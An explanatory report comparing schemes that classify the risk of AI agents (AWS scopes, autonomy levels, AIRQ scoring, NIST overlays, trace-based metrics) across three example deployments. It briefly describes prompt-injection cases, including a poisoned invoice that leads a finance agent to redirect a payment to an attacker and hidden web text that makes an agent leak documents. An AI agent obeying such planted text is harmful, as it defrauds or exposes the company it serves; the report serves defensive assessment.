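Besides the invoice system, Dana's company runs a coding assistant on a developer's laptop and a research agent that writes market reports. Suppose its security team has time to review only one of the three this quarter. OWASP's list of threats doesn't help the team choose, because hidden text could redirect any of the three systems. Counting the threats that apply to each system doesn't help either, because one serious threat can do more harm than eight minor ones.

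Quick screens such as the Rule of Two also do little to distinguish agents, because nearly all agents have the properties these screens check for. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 agents, 98% of which had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

### Seven properties of a deployment

Deployment schemes sort systems by some of the properties in this table. The coding assistant and the research agent are invented, like Dana's system.

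| Property | Invoice system | Coding assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Dana starts it, and it asks her only when it gets stuck | The developer works alongside it and approves each command | An analyst starts it and can then only watch or stop it |
| Authority | Makes payments, edits supplier records | Runs commands with the developer's access | Reads the web and company documents, changes nothing |
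| Untrusted content | Emails and invoices | Public code and web pages | Web pages |
| Number of agents | Two, plus an orchestrator | One | One |
| Memory | Shared, kept for months | Notes in the project folder | None after the report |
| Reversibility | A bank transfer may be lost for good | Code is easy to restore, but stolen data isn't | Nobody can recall a leaked document |
| Operator of the platform | The company | The developer | An outside vendor |

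### AWS's four scopes

In 2025, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a four-scope scheme that uses autonomy and agency. AWS defines agency as what a system is able and permitted to do. The matrix illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Reads data along a fixed path and changes nothing | Suggests free times, and a person books the meeting |
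| 2. Prescribed agency | Makes changes after a person approves them | Proposes a time and asks before it sends invitations |
| 3. Supervised agency | Makes changes without approval once a person starts the task | Books the best time |
| 4. Full agency | Starts tasks by itself | Finds in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books it |

For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas: identity, protection of data and memory, audit, controls on the agent and its model, limits on agency, and orchestration. For audit, for example, AWS calls for a record of each human decision at Scope 2, and a record of all actions and the agent's reasoning at Scope 3. AWS adds that people at the higher scopes approve fewer actions but spend more effort on auditing and maintaining complex controls, so they don't have less to do.

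AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but its scopes increase both together, from none to limited, high and full. The research agent therefore doesn't fit the scopes well. Its read-only access belongs in Scope 1, but that scope also requires a fixed path, and this agent plans its own searches.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, consider autonomy by itself. They define it as the extent to which developers intend an agent to work without its user, and they name each level after the role that the user still has:

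- L1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a credential or wants approval for a consequential action.
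- L5, observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability and its tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it can do little harm if its only tool is a calculator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build themselves, adopts these levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. A company that applied only this rule would control the calculator agent more strictly than a less autonomous agent that could do more harm.

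The levels also don't show whether a person is involved, because a user can be another agent. If the orchestrator approved the finance agent's payments, the finance agent would be at L4 even though no human had looked at them.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make levels comparable between developers. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent operates, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. Testers would first run the agent without any help and rate it L5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it did.

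This test partly measures capability, which the levels are supposed to leave out. Suppose a finance agent never asks for help but often pays the wrong supplier. It would fail the first round, and the testers might rate it below L5 because it did better with advice, even though in use it would still pay the wrong suppliers without asking anyone.

Level numbers from different scales aren't interchangeable either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several, and in one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists, level 2 casts the AI as a consultant, whereas at Feng and colleagues' level 3 the consultant is the user. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels:

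- A0: observe only.
- A1: analyse and recommend.
- A2: act after approval.
- A3: act alone within limits.
- A4: also delegate to other agents.

The research agent would be near the bottom of this scale, at A1, and at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, at L5. The paper aims to define autonomy separately from permission to act, but an agent is at A1 because it can't cause a consequential effect, and whether it can depends largely on its permissions.

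### NIST's overlays and maturity models

NIST plans a series of security control overlays, including one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls made by adapting a standard baseline. Dana's company would use the multi-agent overlay for the invoice system and the single-agent overlay for the other two. The overlays would help it choose controls, but they wouldn't rank the coding assistant against the research agent.

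The agent overlays don't exist yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists both as proposed use cases, and the only outline it offers, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed "AI" to "SI" here too, to comply with an executive order.

Governance maturity models, such as OWASP's from 2026, rate how well an organisation manages its agents. They can't show which of the three systems in Dana's company is riskiest, because all three have the same management. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which describes a scoring method for agents, excludes certifications from its defence score because a vendor can have excellent governance and still sell an agent that has no sandbox.

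### Scoring blast radius

AIRQ, short for AI Risk Quadrant, comes from a project led by Adversa AI, a security vendor. It gives an agent three scores: attack surface (A, from 1 to 10) for how easily an attacker can compromise it, blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) for how much damage could follow, and defence controls (D, from 0 to 15). Blast radius combines six factors, each rated from 0 to 4:

B = 10 × (weighted average of the six ratings) / 4

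The table applies Adversa AI's rubric to the three systems.

| Factor | Weight | Invoice system | Coding assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 20% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Access to files | 15% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Network access | 20% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Access to credentials | 15% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Acting without approval | 15% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deploying software | 15% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Blast radius (B)** | | **4.1** | **7.6** | **2.6** |

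The coding assistant gets the highest rating for credentials because the laptop holds keys to the company's cloud accounts. The invoice system gets a low rating for network access because it connects only to approved services. Another assessor might rate some factors differently, but a one-point difference in one rating moves B by at most 0.5, which wouldn't change the order.

### Three schemes, three rankings

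Each scheme puts a different system first:

| Scheme | Invoice system | Coding assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | **Scope 3** | Scope 2 | Scope 1, with difficulty |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L2 | **L5** |
| AIRQ blast radius | 4.1 | **7.6** | 2.6 |

Feng and colleagues' scheme ranks agents by autonomy and ignores what they can change, so the research agent comes first. AWS ranks it last because the agent changes nothing. Read-only access can still cause harm, because hidden text on a web page could make this agent leak a confidential document, much as an email could make Copilot leak data in EchoLeak.

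AWS ranks the invoice system above the coding assistant because a person approves each of the assistant's actions. AWS later explained that Scope 2 requires this approval before execution, whereas a Scope 3 system acts by itself within set boundaries. If the developer switched off the approval prompts, the coding assistant would move up to Scope 3. Its blast radius would rise only from 7.6 to about 8.4, because it could already reach the same files and keys.

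AIRQ ranks the coding assistant first because of its technical authority. Four of the six factors concern code, files, networks and software deployment, while purchases count only as part of "acting without approval". That factor adds at most 1.5 of the 10 points, whether an agent can spend $100 or $10 million. The scheme suits a company that mainly fears a break-in, but it understates the risk from an agent that handles money.

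None of the three schemes scores reversibility separately, although it may determine which review is most urgent. The invoice system should come first if one fraudulent transfer could cost Dana's company more than it can afford, and the coding assistant should come first if the keys on the laptop give access to the systems that serve the company's customers. The table of properties is more useful for this decision than any of the three rankings because it lists authority, approval and reversibility separately.

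AIRQ's overall score is even less suitable for this purpose. It combines the three scores as follows:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. With that level of defence, the coding assistant scores 7.6, or "minimal risk" in the suggested interpretation, while the research agent, which can do the least damage, scores 2.6, or "critical risk". Adversa AI deliberately penalises agents that can do little, because it intends the score to show how much capability a company can adopt when its defences match that capability. A buyer who reads only the label could easily choose the more dangerous product.

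The separate scores are more informative. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) uses them to sort the 100 agents that Help Net Security described. Forty percent had a large attack surface and weak defences, and only 11% had a large attack surface and strong ones. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring each agent both as the vendor ships it and as the customer configures it, because the two results for one agent can differ more than the averages for whole classes of agent.

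### Measuring attack surface from traces

These schemes rely on descriptions of a system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes measures that a company can compute from a diagram of the system and from traces, which are detailed logs of an agent's test runs.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Scenarios with a policy violation / all scenarios |
| Policy adherence rate | Actions that comply with policy / all actions |
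| Out-of-role action rate | Actions the agent's role forbids / all actions |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action |
| Retrieval risk score | Σ αᵢ r(dᵢ), where r(dᵢ) is the risk of document i and αᵢ is its share of influence on the answer |
| Time to contain | Time of containment − time the incident started |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected value of Σ c(aₜ), the total cost of the agent's actions during an attack of fixed length |

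Suppose the company tests the invoice system in 50 payment runs, each with one poisoned invoice and 60 actions. In two runs, the finance agent changes the supplier's account and pays the attacker, so four of the 3,000 actions break the policy. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of three results from this test: an unsafe action rate of 4% (2 of 50 runs), a policy adherence rate of 99.87% (2,996 of 3,000 actions), or an out-of-role rate of zero, because the finance agent's role allows both edits and payments.

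Privilege-escalation distance also needs care. The path from the invoice to the supplier's record has three steps: the reader agent reads the invoice, the finance agent reads the summary, and the finance agent edits the record. The coding assistant's path has two, from a web page to the assistant and from the assistant to a command. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a longer distance as more barriers. But the reader agent is a weak barrier because it passes the attacker's text along, and a third agent that summarised the summary would lengthen the path without making the fraud harder. Steps normally count equally, so a clerk who phones the supplier to confirm the change adds no more distance than that third agent. The company could give real checks a higher weight.

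The cost function in cost-exploit susceptibility covers API calls, computing, storage and data transfer. This makes the measure less useful to an accounts department than its name suggests, because the $1,840 that went to the attacker would count as zero unless the company added payments to the formula.

Small samples are another problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest running, for example, 100 trials of each type of attack, and blocking a new version if its unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points. If both versions have a true rate of 4%, chance alone would trigger this rule in nearly one comparison out of five. Even with 800 trials of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their testing system as conceptual, so companies have no standard results to compare their own with.

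### What developers publish

A company choosing between products it hasn't installed depends on what the developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 details about each of 30 widely used agents, using public information as of 31 December 2025. They didn't test the products.

Eight of the details concern safety measures such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 resulting entries.

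| Type of agent | Safety entries without information |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The enterprise products, which are closest to what Dana's company might buy, had the most gaps. Across all types, public documents described sandboxing or similar isolation for nine agents and third-party testing for three. Some gaps may be good controls that the developer has but never documented. One of the eight details is known incidents, and a gap there may mean that there were none.

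Staufer and colleagues also rated the products on Feng and colleagues' levels. One product can run at different levels, so a company should classify its own deployment as well as the product. Perplexity's ordinary search assistant is at L2 and its Deep Research mode at L5. HubSpot's Breeze is at L1 to L3 while users build agents, but the finished agents run at L5 when a change in the data starts them automatically. Actions require approval by default, though automatically started agents can run without it.

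### Do the schemes predict incidents?

The work behind these schemes reports no test of whether agents with higher levels or scores have more incidents. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but without one, a company shouldn't use a level or score to predict incidents.

In AIRQ, blast radius is a score that assessors derive partly from whether an agent can run code and reach files. Neelou and colleagues found that tool execution explains 76% of the variance in this score, and Help Net Security calls tool execution the best single predictor. The 76% shows that two parts of the scoring system agree, but it doesn't measure actual losses.

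Published vulnerabilities can't serve as an independent check on AIRQ either, because they already raise its attack-surface score. A serious CVE can add up to two points to a factor's rating. Vulnerability counts also reflect scrutiny, as with OpenClaw, so Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". The AI Agent Index has a similar limitation. It found incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code. Claude Code was also the only product with information on all eight safety details, so an analyst who correlated incidents with documentation might wrongly conclude that publishing safety information makes an agent dangerous.

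For a fair test, researchers would score several hundred deployments in advance, monitor them all in the same way for a year or more, and compare their losses. They would also need to know how each company had configured its agents and how much work the agents did, since a system that pays 10,000 invoices has more chances to fail than one that pays twelve. Dana's company has too few systems for such a study, with only three, but it can record the seven properties when it approves an agent, update the record whenever someone adds a tool or removes an approval step, and note which property mattered each time something goes wrong.
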